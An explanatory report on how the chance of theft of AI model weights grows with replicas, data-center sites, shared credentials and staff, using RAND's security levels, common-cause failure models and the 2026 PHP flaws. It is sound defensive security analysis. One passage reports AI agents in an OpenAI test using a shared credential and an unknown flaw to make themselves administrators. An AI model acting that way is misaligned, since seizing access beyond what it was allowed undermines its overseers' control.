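# How the risk of model weight theft grows with copies, sites and staff

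## What is an inference fleet, and where do copies of the weights sit?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind Claude or ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program running on thousands of chips adjusts these numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. A study of weight theft by the research organization RAND (2024), which supplied much of the vocabulary for later work, describes weights as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer.

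Inference is running a trained model, as opposed to training it. An inference fleet is all the servers that do this to answer users' requests. Each server needs the weights, or a part of them, close at hand. A laboratory that only studied its model could keep the file on a few guarded machines, but a company that sells answers to millions of people has to copy it many times, often onto hardware that other companies own. The rest of this report is about how those copies change the exposure of the weights, meaning the chance that someone steals at least one usable copy over a stated period.

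### From chip to region

The basic unit of a fleet is the replica, one complete running copy of the model. A replica does its arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips built for that work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A large model is far too big to fit on a single accelerator.

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish the models' sizes, so this example uses a made-up model with one trillion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each. It fills two terabytes, which agrees with RAND's 2024 estimate that the largest models needed terabytes of storage. Developers often use fewer bits per weight to save money, a practice called quantization. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a common type of server holds eight of them, for a total of 640 gigabytes. The example model therefore needs at least four servers, and in practice more, because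 the chips also need room for the working data of each conversation.

Engineers divide the model in two main ways. They can cut the large tables of numbers inside each layer into slices, so that several chips each do part of the same multiplication, or they can put different layers on different chips and pass the intermediate results from one chip to the next. Many systems combine the two. Either way, each server, or serving node, in the example holds about a quarter of the weights. A thief who copied the accelerator memory of one node could not run the model without the other three quarters.

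This protection is a side effect of the hardware, and newer hardware weakens it. Amazon links 64 Trainium2 chips into a unit called an UltraServer that shares about six terabytes of memory, according to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026). The example model would easily fit in that memory, and the trade publication notes that many inference jobs can stay inside one UltraServer. An attacker who controlled an entire UltraServer holding the model could reach a full copy of the weights.

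Each node is in a site, which is one data center, and cloud companies call a group of nearby sites a region. Providers run a model in several regions to shorten the wait for users and to serve customers whose data must stay in a given country. An operator has good reason to keep a full set of weight files in each region, because moving two terabytes across an ocean at every server restart would be slow and expensive.

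### Where the copies are

The running model is split across chips, but the complete set of weights is usually stored in one place, though the operator may divide it into many files for convenience. No major developer publishes the locations of all its copies, and arrangements differ, so the table below describes how large models are typically served, not any one company's system.

| Place | What it holds | Who can typically reach it |
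|---|---|---|
| Master store | Complete files of current, past and unreleased models | Storage and security administrators, key holders, researchers with read permission |
| Regional stores | Complete files, near the servers that load them | The developer's deployment engineers, the cloud company's storage staff |
| Node disks | Complete files or the node's own share, cached for quick restarts | Engineers on call, cloud administrators, technicians who replace drives |
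| Host memory (a server's ordinary memory) | All or part of the weights, mostly while the node loads them | Anyone with administrator rights on the node or on the software beneath it |
| Accelerator memory | A slice on each chip, a whole model across the replica | The same administrators, and the people who write the serving software |
| Backups | Complete files, sometimes of older versions | Backup administrators, storage contractors |
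| Research and evaluation copies | Complete files, often in modified versions | Researchers, internal testers, outside evaluators who run the model themselves |
| Partner copies | Complete files on another organization's hardware | The partner's administrators and technicians, alongside the developer's staff |

A technician who steals an encrypted drive still needs the key to read the weights. Encryption helps less as the weights get closer to the chip, because in ordinary hardware the accelerator has to hold them unencrypted to multiply them.

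Several rows of the table are outside the inference fleet. RAND considered five settings where a developer must protect weights: training, research, internal use, public service through an API (the interface through which customers' programs send requests), and on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model itself. A count of public-facing servers covers only one of the five. RAND also lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route, so a forgotten test copy can matter more than another thousand well-run nodes.

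In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that weights are easier to protect than research know-how, since they exist as concrete files in well-defined locations and a company can centralize them on secured servers. The comparison is surely right, because nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. But a company has to choose to centralize its weights, and serving customers commercially gives it reasons to spread them out. Each new region and hosting partner adds to the places where the weights are stored.

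The number of people with access to the weights is harder to estimate than the number of places that hold them. Dean (2025) assumed in *Security Forecast* that around 1,000 employees at leading US companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. This figure is a forecasting assumption rather than a head count, and it leaves out the cloud administrators and data center technicians in the right-hand column of the table because it covers only the developers' own staff.

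### The size of one fleet

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has disclosed more about its hardware than most of its competitors, partly because it filed in 2026 to go public. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. It also announced more inference capacity in Asia and Europe, and described Claude as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms (Amazon, Google and Microsoft).

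Anthropic's list of hosts has grown since. Converge Digest listed access to as many as one million Google TPUs, an agreement with the cloud company CoreWeave, and planned campuses in Texas and New York with the data center company Fluidstack. Anthropic also leased an entire site in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, from SpaceX, according to the same report. Forlini (2026), citing the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists AMD chips alongside the Amazon, Google and Nvidia hardware. The prospectus also describes software that distributes work among the chips and clouds. The software can send a request only to a site that already has the weights, so distributing work this way requires standing copies with several providers at once.

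A company with its own data centers may still keep copies of the weights at several sites, in buildings that others manage. In the autumn of 2026, under a program named Anthropic Direct, Anthropic began signing leases for what Forlini describes as essentially its own data centers. Outside partners will find the land and power for them, then manage the buildings.

Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the press accounts of its prospectus include the figures that would matter most for theft, which are the number of replicas, the number of sites that hold weights, the size of the models and the number of people with access. Anthropic also gives only one total for training and serving together. As a rough estimate, if half of the million Trainium2 chips served users, in units of 64 with one replica per unit, there would be about 7,800 replicas on that type of chip alone. The true number could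 easily be several times larger or smaller, and the replicas would be split among several models. A fleet of this size plausibly has thousands of running copies and far fewer complete sets of files in storage.

### What a thief gains

Someone can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the imitator asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Model extraction goes further and tries to work out some or all of the weights from the outputs. RAND lists both among the attack routes specific to AI. Both use the public interface, and a fleet of ten replicas gives an imitator the same answers as a fleet of ten thousand, so the question of whether risk grows with the fleet applies only to direct theft of the weights. The imitator is limited instead by the number of questions the developer allows and the cost of training the second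 model, which may well turn out worse than the original.

The theft of model weights is permanent, because the thief can duplicate the file and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer still has its own file, so it may not notice the theft. By contrast, a developer can withdraw a model that stays on its own servers. When the US government ordered a halt to all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company could withdraw them because customers had only ever sent requests to machines that ran the models for them. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

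A thief who has the weights can also avoid the developer's other safeguards. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, pointed out that monitoring customers' requests does not constrain someone who runs the model independently. A thief can also train away the refusals that developers train into a model.

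Stealing a model also saves the cost of training it, which is far higher than the cost of running a single copy. RAND's figures are from 2024 and describe models long since overtaken, but they show the size of the gap. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Running a model for the whole world is expensive, and Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, by Forlini's account. But a thief doesn't have to serve those customers and needs only one replica, which in the example above took a handful of servers.

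The thief does need some skill and a knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights, and Nevo said this does not always fully work, but neither treated it as much of an obstacle. Rodriguez raised a better objection, that a stolen model soon falls behind the next generation. Nevo agreed that this matters in a race between countries, though even there a theft might be worth years. But if a stolen model can already do the harm someone wants to do, the release of a better one a few months later does not change that.

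### Who might try

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation, because hobbyists and intelligence agencies pose such different threats that a single chance of theft for both would mean little. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can withstand attacks of that class.

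| Attackers | Team | Time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop them |
| OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most |
| OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: can likely stop them |
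| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: can likely stop most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

The team sizes and budgets are rough equivalents. The third row awkwardly combines crime syndicates with insiders, people whose jobs give them access that could be used in a theft. An insider may have no budget at all. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though the defenses partly differ.

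The wording in the last column becomes more guarded toward the bottom. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the gravest operations. RAND rates what each class of attacker can do in a single operation, and notes that the chance of at least one success is higher across many attempts. It estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount OC4-class operations more than 100 times a year.

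"Likely" is also too imprecise to calculate with, because RAND's definitions of the levels give no probability or time period. Dean supplied both for the forecast, defining a level as a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. Neither version includes the number of copies.

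## How does the chance of theft grow with the number of copies?

A fleet's exposure depends on how thousands of small chances of theft combine. These chances are not independent, because the fleet's machines run the same software under the same administrators. The simplest calculation treats them as independent, which makes large fleets look very dangerous.

### Every copy as a separate gamble

Let p be the chance that someone steals the weights from one particular copy within a year, and let n be the number of copies. The copy gets through the year safely with a chance of 1 − p. If the copies are independent, so that a theft from one makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely, then two copies both get through with a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n get through with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The exposure P is the chance that at least one of them does not:

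P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000, and that every serving node holds a usable copy.

| Nodes | Average thefts a year (np) | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

While np is small, the chance of at least one theft in a year grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes. Going from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 raises it from 9.5% to 18%. This is slightly less than double because np counts a year with two thefts twice, but the difference is small because such years are still rare. They are common at 100,000 nodes, where the fleet suffers one theft a year on average, but some years have two or three and about 37% have none. Doubling the fleet again raises the chance by a much smaller proportion,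 but only because a theft was already likely.

For small p the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where e is about 2.718, so in practice only the product of p and n matters. Ten thousand nodes that each have a one in 100,000 chance of theft face about the same overall risk as ten nodes that each have a one in 100 chance. Extra years add risk in the same way as extra copies, so over five years the 10,000 nodes in the table face a 39% chance of at least one theft.

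Even if the thefts of different copies are not independent, the exposure is at most np, the sum of the separate chances, and at least p, the chance for a single copy. For 100,000 nodes, that range is 0.001% to 100%. Independence puts the exposure in the upper part of the range, and a strong link between the copies can bring it down almost to 0.001%.

### Copies that share a weakness

In reliability engineering, Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* distinguishes why one item failed (the root cause) from why several failed together (the coupling factor). Engineers find coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same software, maintenance staff or location. Operators build most of these similarities into an inference fleet on purpose, because identical machines are cheaper to run and repair. One flaw, stolen key or corrupt administrator can therefore expose many copies of the weights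 at once, which is a shared-cause compromise.

The standard model splits each copy's risk in two. A share b comes from causes that hit every copy together, and the rest, 1 − b, belongs to that copy alone:

P = 1 − (1 − bp) × (1 − (1 − b)p)^n

The first bracket is the chance that no shared cause of theft occurs during the year. The second, raised to the power n, is the chance that no copy is stolen through a cause specific to that copy. The results below are for p = 1% and 100 copies.

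| Share of risk common to all copies (b) | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 1 | 1% |

Exposure falls as the copies become more alike because the same number of openings fall in fewer years. Since p is the same in every row, an average of about one copy a year opens to a thief in each. When b is 0, the copies open separately, and the openings are spread over 63 years in every 100. When b is 1, all 100 copies open together in one year out of 100, and there is no theft in the other 99 years. The thief needs only one copy, so the other 99 open copies add nothing to the loss.

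Engineers built the model for the opposite problem. A nuclear plant has spare pumps so that one can fail safely, and the danger is that they all fail together. Suppose two pumps each have a 1% chance of failing when needed. Both fail about once in 10,000 demands if they are independent, but about once in 900 if a tenth of each pump's risk is shared. That small amount of correlation makes a double failure about 11 times as likely.

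*Common Cause Failure Modeling* (Stott, Britton and colleagues) traces the idea to WASH-1400, a 1975 American reactor safety study that brought "common mode" failures into risk assessment. The study's numbers were controversial from the start, and Joel Yellin of RAND called the validity of the procedure behind them "extremely weak". Also in 1975, Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, whose beta is the b used here. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) set out the techniques for the nuclear industry. According to Rausand, engineers still use the beta-factor model more than any other, and it is a preferred method in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems.

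Correlation raises the risk for a plant, which is in trouble only when all its pumps fail, but lowers it for a developer, who is in trouble as soon as one copy is stolen. A large model split across several servers is partly in the plant's position, because a thief needs every part. Suppose the two-terabyte model that needs four servers runs on a fleet of 10,000 nodes, each holding only a quarter of the weights. A thief who breaks into scattered nodes must get at least one node with each quarter. If each node has a one in 100,000 chance of being broken into during a year, and the break-ins are fully independent, the chance of collecting all four quarters within the year is about one in 2.7 million. If a tenth of each node's risk is shared across the fleet, the chance more than triples, to about one in 800,000, because a single flaw can then expose all four quarters together. Splitting the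 model therefore protects very well against scattered break-ins, but not against someone who controls the whole fleet. The protection is also lost if the nodes keep complete files on their disks.

The table above could mislead an operator into making machines more alike to be safer. Rausand points out that the beta-factor model holds an item's total failure rate fixed, so reducing the shared part increases the individual part in the model. This doesn't happen in real fleets. In the row where b is 0.9, each copy has a shared risk of 0.9% and an individual risk of 0.1%, and the exposure is 10.3%. If the operator removed the shared risk completely, the model with fixed p would give the exposure in the first row, 63%. In reality, the individual risk would stay at 0.1% per copy and the exposure would fall to 9.5%.

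It is safer to estimate the risk from each cause separately and then ask how a change would affect each one. Suppose that a central service for encryption keys added 0.5 percentage points to the shared risk, because it created another way to unlock every copy, but halved the individual risk of each copy. With 100 copies, exposure would drop from 10.3% to 6.2%. With 10 copies, exposure would rise slightly, because there would be fewer individual risks to reduce.

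### Flaws that open some copies

The beta-factor model also assumes that each event exposes either one copy or all of them. Most software flaws expose several copies but not all, because operators patch some machines late or configure them differently.

The binomial failure rate model, an older approach that Stott and colleagues trace to work by Marshall and Olkin in 1967, handles this better. It assumes that shocks arrive at random and that each component then has a certain chance of failing. For a fleet, the shock would be the discovery of a flaw in shared software, and the chance would be that a given node is still vulnerable when attackers arrive. If the operator overlooks one node in 1,000, a fleet of 100 nodes has a 9.5% chance of leaving at least one vulnerable, and a fleet of 10,000 almost certainly leaves some. So the number of copies matters even for a flaw that they all share,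 provided that attackers can find the vulnerable nodes and that those nodes hold something worth taking.

The flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, that became public in October 2026 show how a shared cause can affect a very large number of machines. On October 21, PHP's developers fixed two flaws, rated 9.2 out of 10 for danger, that could let attackers take over servers without logging in, according to ABC News' *Urgent security fix issued* (2026). Nearly 70% of the internet was thought to use PHP. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations that could not patch immediately to consider taking their systems offline. Inference servers mostly run other software, so this case can't be used to estimate p for model weights.

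Jacobson (2026) explained in *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* that the weakness was in PHP's core, so every unpatched system was vulnerable, however carefully its owner had written the website. The flaw had been there for more than a decade. An owner who looked only at their own site's record of no break-ins would have put the chance of one near zero, and so would millions of others whose servers had the same flaw.

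The damage was still much smaller than "all copies at once". Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the wave of mass break-ins many had expected did not come, because the largest hosting companies received fixes before the public did and the secret was largely kept. The flaws were also hard to exploit. A week after the patches, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that 24 firewalls had been compromised, after attacks on targets in four countries. That is a tiny fraction of the machines at risk, but it was enough for any attacker who needed only one success.

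Releasing a fix for a shared flaw can also alert attackers to it. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out, when many servers were still running outdated versions. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete fix for the October pair. An operator that patched all its machines on the first day was therefore exposed again a month later.

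### Separate terms for systems, sites, nodes and people

In a real fleet, a node shares its building with its neighbors, its software with the whole fleet, and its administrators with some other set of machines. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem of overlapping groups in the software that controls industrial plants. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, they adapted the beta-factor model so that one component could belong to several groups with different common causes.

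A simple version for model weights has four layers. Let c be the yearly chance of a theft through systems that the whole fleet shares, such as the master store or the software that installs updates. Let s be the chance of a theft through weaknesses particular to one site, q the chance for one node, and h the chance that one person with access takes the weights. With S sites, N nodes and H people,

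P = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − s)^S × (1 − q)^N × (1 − h)^H

Each possible theft should be counted in only one layer. If a burglar breaks into a data center and copies a disk, the theft counts under the site, even though the disk is in a node. If an engineer decides to sell the weights, it counts under people, but if a hacker steals that engineer's password to the master store, it counts under shared systems.

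All the numbers in this example are invented. The last column gives the whole fleet's exposure if the count in that row doubles and everything else stays the same.

| Layer | Count | Yearly chance for each | Contribution alone | Total if the count doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared systems | 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Sites | 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Nodes | 10,000 | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
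| People | 500 | 0.002% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Whole fleet | | | about 5.0% | |

The 10,000 nodes are by far the largest count in the table, but they contribute only about a fiftieth of the risk. Doubling them would raise the total from 5.0% to 5.1%, while adding twenty sites would raise it to 6.9%. An operator with these numbers could add a great many servers to its existing buildings before the risk rose as much as it would from opening a few new ones. Doubling nodes, sites and people together would raise the risk to 7.9%, well short of double, because the shared systems would still be a single target. Halving the risk from the shared systems would lower the original 5.0% to 4.0%.

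Different inputs would change the ranking, though. The example gives each node a chance of one in ten million, a hundred times lower than the figure at the start of this section. With the higher figure, the total rises to 14%, and doubling the nodes takes it to 22%. There are reasons to expect a low chance per node, since many nodes hold only part of the model and most ways of reaching one pass through a shared system that the example counts separately. But if an operator stores complete, readable files on every node and lets many separate teams log in, the node term could easily become the largest.

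The figure for people is no more certain. A 0.002% chance per person per year means an average of one theft for every 50,000 years of work by someone with access, and only a long record of actual leaks could show whether that is reasonable. The formula also assumes the 500 people act independently, so it leaves out colleagues who act together.

### Attackers choose their targets

All these formulas assume that theft is random, with some fixed chance of hitting each copy. That assumption is reasonable for criminals who scan the whole internet for an unpatched program. It fits a deliberate operation much less well, because a spy agency looks for the easiest way in and concentrates its effort there.

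In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses a city's walls to describe three ways that security can depend on the efforts of several people. Safety may depend on the builders' combined effort, on the lowest point of the wall (the weakest link), or, where there are several walls, on the highest one (the best shot). When there are many copies of a model's weights, theft is mostly a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

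In Varian's weakest-link case, adding more guardians of copies does not change reliability if they all have the same costs and the same stake in success. If their costs differ, reliability depends on whoever has the highest cost of effort, and a larger group is likely to include someone worse placed than anyone in a smaller one. A thousand more nodes with the same setup and the same guards would therefore not weaken security, but one site with an understaffed night shift might, and so might one hosting company with little to lose from a theft.

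The first formula can also give the chance that at least one site is badly configured. If one site in 50 is badly configured, a fleet of 20 sites has a 33% chance of including at least one such site, and a fleet of 40 has a 55% chance. Here n is the number of opportunities to make a mistake, which the attacker then has to find.

A targeted attacker also has a limited number of tries. Suppose a team can make six attempts a year and the defenses meet Dean's standard, with a 95% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 26%. Adding copies changes that figure only if it gives the team a better choice of target, whereas a second hostile agency with the same resources would raise it to about 46%.

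*The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an essay on the popular saying, argues that properly designed secure systems are never chains, because their designers build in more protection than they need, just as aircraft designers make sure a plane does not depend on a single engine. This is right about the defenses around any one copy, but not about the whole fleet, because a thief needs to steal only one copy. If a thief at a site has to get past three independent barriers, and each fails one time in ten, the chance of getting past all three is one in 1,000. Across twenty such sites, the chance of at least one theft is about 2%, assuming a serious attempt at every site. The risk is higher if the barriers are not independent. If a single stolen account gets a thief past all three, they protect the copy no better than one barrier would.

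The value of p can also change while the servers stay the same. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts, and each side's effort depends on its cost compared with what is at stake. The attacker gives up if the defender has the better ratio of stakes to cost, but if the attacker has the better ratio, attacks continue even though the defender has to make the greatest possible effort. Companies run more copies of a model because it is in demand, and a model in demand is usually worth more to a thief. So p may well rise as n rises, even if every machine is as well guarded as before. The number of copies would then appear to predict theft partly because both depend on the model's value.

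### More copies can also raise the alarm

Defenders can also learn from many machines, though the formulas so far include only the attacker's learning. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) notes that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the patches came out. A company that watches very many machines has a better chance of seeing a new attack early, and it can use what it learns from one machine to protect the others.

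In an invented example, an attacker tries to steal copies one after another, with a 1% chance of success on each try. Each failed try has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, after which the operator fixes the vulnerability everywhere.

| Copies | Chance of theft without alarms | Chance of theft with alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.2% |

Without alarms, the attacker almost always succeeds eventually. With alarms, the chance of theft levels off at 9.2% as the number of copies grows, because an alarm nearly always ends the campaign before the attacker has tried every copy. This ceiling is roughly the chance of success on each try divided by the sum of the chances of success and alarm on that try, so even an alarm that usually fails to sound helps a lot against an attacker who needs many tries.

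The benefit of watched machines depends on the attacker making mistakes that the operator can see. Someone who knows of one weak site and gets in on the first try gives no warning. The operator must also act on the alarm across the whole fleet, which is harder when the machines belong to several companies. An alarm that sounds after the weights have left is of little use, though a very large file takes time to move, which gives the defenders another chance to notice. So watched machines mainly lower the risk from scattered, repeated attempts, which is the risk that is so large under the independent formula. They do less to protect shared systems, where one successful attack can be enough to steal the weights.

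### When p changes

A security estimate also goes out of date as soon as attackers learn something new. The PHP flaws show how quickly that can happen. Whittaker writes that researchers found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they could not be exploited. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to help develop working attacks. Jacobson dates the discovery to August and credits an OpenAI model. The servers became much easier to break into, though nothing about them had to change.

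If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, p rises from year to year even if the fleet doesn't change. For 10,000 nodes where p starts at one in 100,000, the chance of at least one theft over three years is 26% if p stays constant and 50% if it doubles every year. With p constant, a fleet would need more than 23,000 nodes to reach 50% over the same period. A rise in p also affects every copy at once, whereas expanding the fleet takes money and construction.

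AI also helps defenders. According to ABC News, OpenAI said it had spent two months preparing fixes with a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies before the flaws became public, and that it believed its model had found them before hackers could use them. Arghire dates the first attempts to October 17, before the patches were ready, but the fixes reached many servers before the mass attacks. Whether faster discovery raises or lowers p in the long run depends on whether operators can install repairs faster than attackers can use the flaws. Operators with few kinds of software and full control of their machines have an advantage in this.

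### Nobody has measured p

No one has published a measured value of p for a real inference fleet. The nearest substitute is RAND's table of how feasible various attacks are for each class of attacker, which gives rounded averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts about tentative scores, revised the scores after their comments, and then held workshops to discuss them. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. This careful method can reasonably rank one attack above another, but it doesn't produce a yearly probability that could be used in a formula with thousands of copies, where a tenfold error in p causes a tenfold error in np.

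The nuclear industry has had decades to collect data on common cause failures and still has trouble estimating their rate. Stott and colleagues note that the common failure database records failures but not how many times plants called on the equipment, so analysts have to estimate that number from other records. Deciding whether two failures had a common cause also takes judgment. They warn against applying generic nuclear figures to spacecraft without checking the assumptions behind them. Data on weight theft have the same gap, since a few thefts are public but the number of serious attempts is not. The gap is worse for weight theft because attackers try to hide what they have done.

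Using a value of b from engineering would be no safer. Rausand reports that the IEC 61508 checklist, which has about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and staff training, gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions in a safety system, and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and valves. Those figures describe equipment whose designers tried to keep failures separate. The shared part is probably much larger in a fleet of nearly identical servers under one set of administrators.

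Uncertainty about p also changes the curve. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.00002 or practically zero, so that its average is still 0.00001. The exposure for 100,000 nodes is then either 86% or almost zero, which averages to 43%, compared with 63% if p were known to be 0.00001. This uncertainty acts like a shared cause, because if the defenses are weak, they are weak for every copy. Putting a single best guess for p into the independent formula therefore overstates the exposure of a large fleet and hides the wide gap between the two possible values.

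A record without thefts is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a developer has run a fleet of constant size for five years without a theft. If the risk of theft were 45% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of such a record, so by the usual statistical standard five clean years rule out only annual risks above 45%. An annual risk of 5%, as in the layered example, would produce the same record 77% of the time, and a risk of 30% would produce it 17% of the time. This assumes the developer would have noticed a theft, which is far from certain when the original file stays in place.

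## Where can weights be taken on the way from storage to the chip?

Before a new model can serve customers, the developer has to copy its weights from the training cluster to central storage, then to storage in each region, and then into the memory of the servers that will run it. At each step, the program that copies the weights needs permission to read them. Modern encryption is very hard to break, so a thief will usually try to get that permission instead.

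### One release, step by step

Programs log in to storage much as people do, with an account (called a service identity) and a secret. Storage services normally encrypt the files on their disks and decrypt them automatically for any identity with permission to read them. A stolen drive is therefore useless without the key, but someone who takes over a program with read permission gets the decrypted file.

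No major developer describes its release process in this much detail, so the table shows a common arrangement with rough machine counts.

| Step | State of the weights | Identity with read access | Machines that share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export from training | Encrypted on disk, readable in the export program's memory | The export job, often under the training cluster's account | Dozens to thousands |
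| Registry (the list of versions) and storage bucket (the files) | Encrypted, but the storage service decrypts for permitted readers | Release software and the serving fleet | Up to the whole fleet |
| Copying between regions | Encrypted on the network and again on arrival | A replication service | A handful, with access to every region |
| Disk caches and copying between nodes | Usually encrypted on disk, often readable on the cluster's internal network | The serving software's account | Every node in a cluster, sometimes more |
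| Host memory | Readable | The same account | The same nodes |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | The same account | The same nodes |
| Deletion | Leftover copies are still encrypted, but usable as long as the key exists | Storage and backup software | A handful |

Export can produce more copies than the developer intended to keep. Training spreads the weights over many chips, and software has to gather them, convert them to the format the servers use, and often compress them. Each conversion can leave another complete set of files behind. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loading system for very large models that begins by writing the whole model to disk a second time, already divided among the chips that will run it. Those files suit one arrangement of chips, so an operator with several arrangements would need a set for each.

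The serving fleet's account probably matters most for theft. Operators start thousands of identical servers from one template, and it is easiest to give them all the same account. This can undo the protection that comes from splitting a model across servers. Scattered break-ins had a one in 2.7 million chance per year of exposing the two-terabyte example model, on the assumption that each of the 10,000 nodes yielded only its own quarter. If a node's account can read the complete files in regional storage, the thief can request the other three quarters from there, and the chance goes back up to 9.5%. An operator can avoid this by letting each node read only its own share, but must then manage many more permissions.

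Companies rarely disclose how widely they share such accounts. In a technical report on an intrusion in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that many of its research workloads had used the same credential for Artifactory, JFrog's store of software packages. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads only after AI agents in one of its own tests had used it, together with a previously unknown flaw, to make themselves administrators. The store supplied software, not weights. But engineers had shared the credential because every workload needed to install packages, and they have a similar reason to share credentials for weights, because every serving node needs to load a model.

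### Why fast scaling means more copies and wider permissions

Servers load weights far more often than once per release. *InstantInfer* (2026) lists the main occasions: a request for a model that is not running, a burst of traffic that needs more replicas, an update to the weights or to how the model is divided, and recovery from a crash. Users wait while the weights load. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues measured cold starts, in which a server starts from nothing, at 57 to 85 seconds for models with at most 14 billion weights.

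One remedy is to keep the weights near the chips before they are needed. Some systems store them in each server's host memory, but Kim and colleagues cite a production record in which the weights were missing from that memory in 20 to 46% of loads, most often because the operator was expanding one model onto several servers at once. An operator can reduce these misses by caching the model on more servers than currently run it. *λScale* (2025) describes a platform that sends the model to many nodes at once, and the nodes start answering requests together before all the weights have arrived. The platform also keeps copies in both host memory and accelerator memory.

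Read permissions widen for a similar reason. The software that assigns jobs to servers works best when it can put any model on any free machine. This requires every machine to already have permission to read every model, because operators don't want to edit permissions during a surge in demand. As a result, a server that normally runs a small model may be able to read the files of the company's most valuable one.

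FlashBoot shows how fast copying weights between servers has become. Zhu and colleagues tested it on an Nvidia rack whose servers have four accelerators each, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights. Starting from one server that already had the model loaded, FlashBoot loaded it onto eight more in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for the best existing method. At about four bits per weight, the model's files take up 805 gigabytes. A single server can hold the entire model, so a break-in at one server could expose all of it.

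FlashBoot gets most of its gain by removing the setup that used to precede each transfer. It puts the weights on each chip in one continuous block of memory and issues a 64-byte handle for it. Another server can use the handle to read the block as if it were local memory. The hardware's security service checks permission per user, so all the participating servers must run as the same user. The server that issued the handle does not approve later copies. A thief who controlled any machine in the group could therefore steal the weights nearly as easily as one who controlled the server holding them. An operator that wants a record of each copy has to keep it somewhere else, for instance in the program that passes the handles around.

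RAND expected the size of frontier models to make unauthorized copying easier to notice. That expectation is still sound at the boundary of a data center, where connections to the outside are much slower than those inside. It has become doubtful within the fleet, because a transfer of 800 gigabytes in a third of a second may be an ordinary response to a rise in demand.

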